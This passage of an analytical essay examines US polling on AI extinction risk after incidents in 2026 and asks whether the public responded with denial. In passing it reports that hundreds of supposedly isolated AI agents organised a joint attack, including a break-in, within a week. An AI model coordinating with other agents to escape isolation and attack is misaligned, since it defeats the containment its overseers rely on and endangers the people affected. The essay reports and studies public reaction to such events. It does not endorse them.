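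Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years, and conservatives began slightly more worried, so a conservative outlook does not make the danger impossible to face. One explanation is that many conservatives trust a Republican president who dismisses the danger. Another is that they resist a conclusion that seems to require regulation, which would be a form of denial if the evidence would otherwise have persuaded them. A third is that liberals became more worried partly because Trump supports the industry. YouGov's totals are compatible with all three.

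The timing is evidence against shock as the explanation. YouGov found that concern about extinction was already rising in 2025, before anyone knew about the incidents. If the attack had frightened conservatives into denial, their concern should have dropped after July, but it ended at its 2023 level. Conservatives as a group do not reject the danger either. In the *Politico* poll, 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and 44 per cent wanted a pause.

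The water filter experiment described earlier suggests a way to check for denial here. Researchers could give conservatives the same account of the break-in, followed by one of two randomly chosen proposals, a new federal regulator or tighter security against foreign theft of AI models. They would then ask how likely AI is to escape human control. If the people who read about the regulator gave lower estimates, some of them would be rejecting the danger because they disliked the proposal.

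It is harder to tell whether Trump himself was in denial. He dismissed warnings about extinction, but he could have had reason to say the same things in public if he thought the danger was real and China's lead was more dangerous. If OpenAI knew what its agents had done, its silence about the wiki was not denial, because keeping bad news from others requires believing it.

A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their main concerns. Some were probably practising defensive avoidance. Others may have felt as helpless as Theusch, or may have been thinking of extinction in some distant century. Jain, who directs political data for the magazine that ran the poll, argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. These voters had set the danger aside before July, so the shock of the attack cannot have made them do so.

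The polls were also badly suited to finding denial, because they asked whether people were worried rather than what they believed about events. None of the results described here shows how many Americans had heard of the break-in, how many believed it had happened, or what they thought had caused it. If 40 per cent had never heard of it, their calm would not show how people respond to a shock.

### Whether these events can test the claim

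Buteau's claim is about a shock so great that people cannot believe it. The incidents of 2026 killed nobody, and most Americans experienced them as news about companies whose computers they had never used. In severity they resemble the mildest messages in the fear experiments, or the near misses that lead people to conclude that the system worked. They are mixed evidence on whether a small warning is enough to produce action. Companies paused within weeks and the White House obtained voluntary promises within about ten weeks, but Congress had passed no safety law after nearly five months. These responses cannot show what would happen after an AI accident that killed thousands of people.

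The attack might still count as extreme in the other sense of "shocking", meaning improbable. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents, each supposedly isolated, would organise a joint attack within a week. Cotra studies such risks professionally, and the scale surprised even her, but she accepted it because she had the agents' own messages in front of her. This is only one case, and she is an expert with unusual access, but it suggests that good records can make an improbable event believable.

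People also seemed able to contemplate extinction, the extreme outcome that the attack was supposed to warn of. In a Quinnipiac telephone poll, 73 per cent of Americans said that it concerned them, and only 11 per cent said that they were not concerned at all. Saying so is easy, and some may have expressed concern without much feeling. Even so, if the thought were too painful to admit, more people should have said that there was nothing to worry about.

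A larger accident would be a better test if pollsters prepared for it. They could start asking the same questions every month, including whether people had heard of the latest incident, whether they believed the reports, what they thought had caused it and whether they knew of anything that would prevent another. After a disaster, a sudden rise in the number of people who had heard the news but rejected well-confirmed reports would be the first direct evidence for Buteau's upper limit. Without answers from before the disaster, nobody could distinguish those people from those who would have doubted any news about AI.
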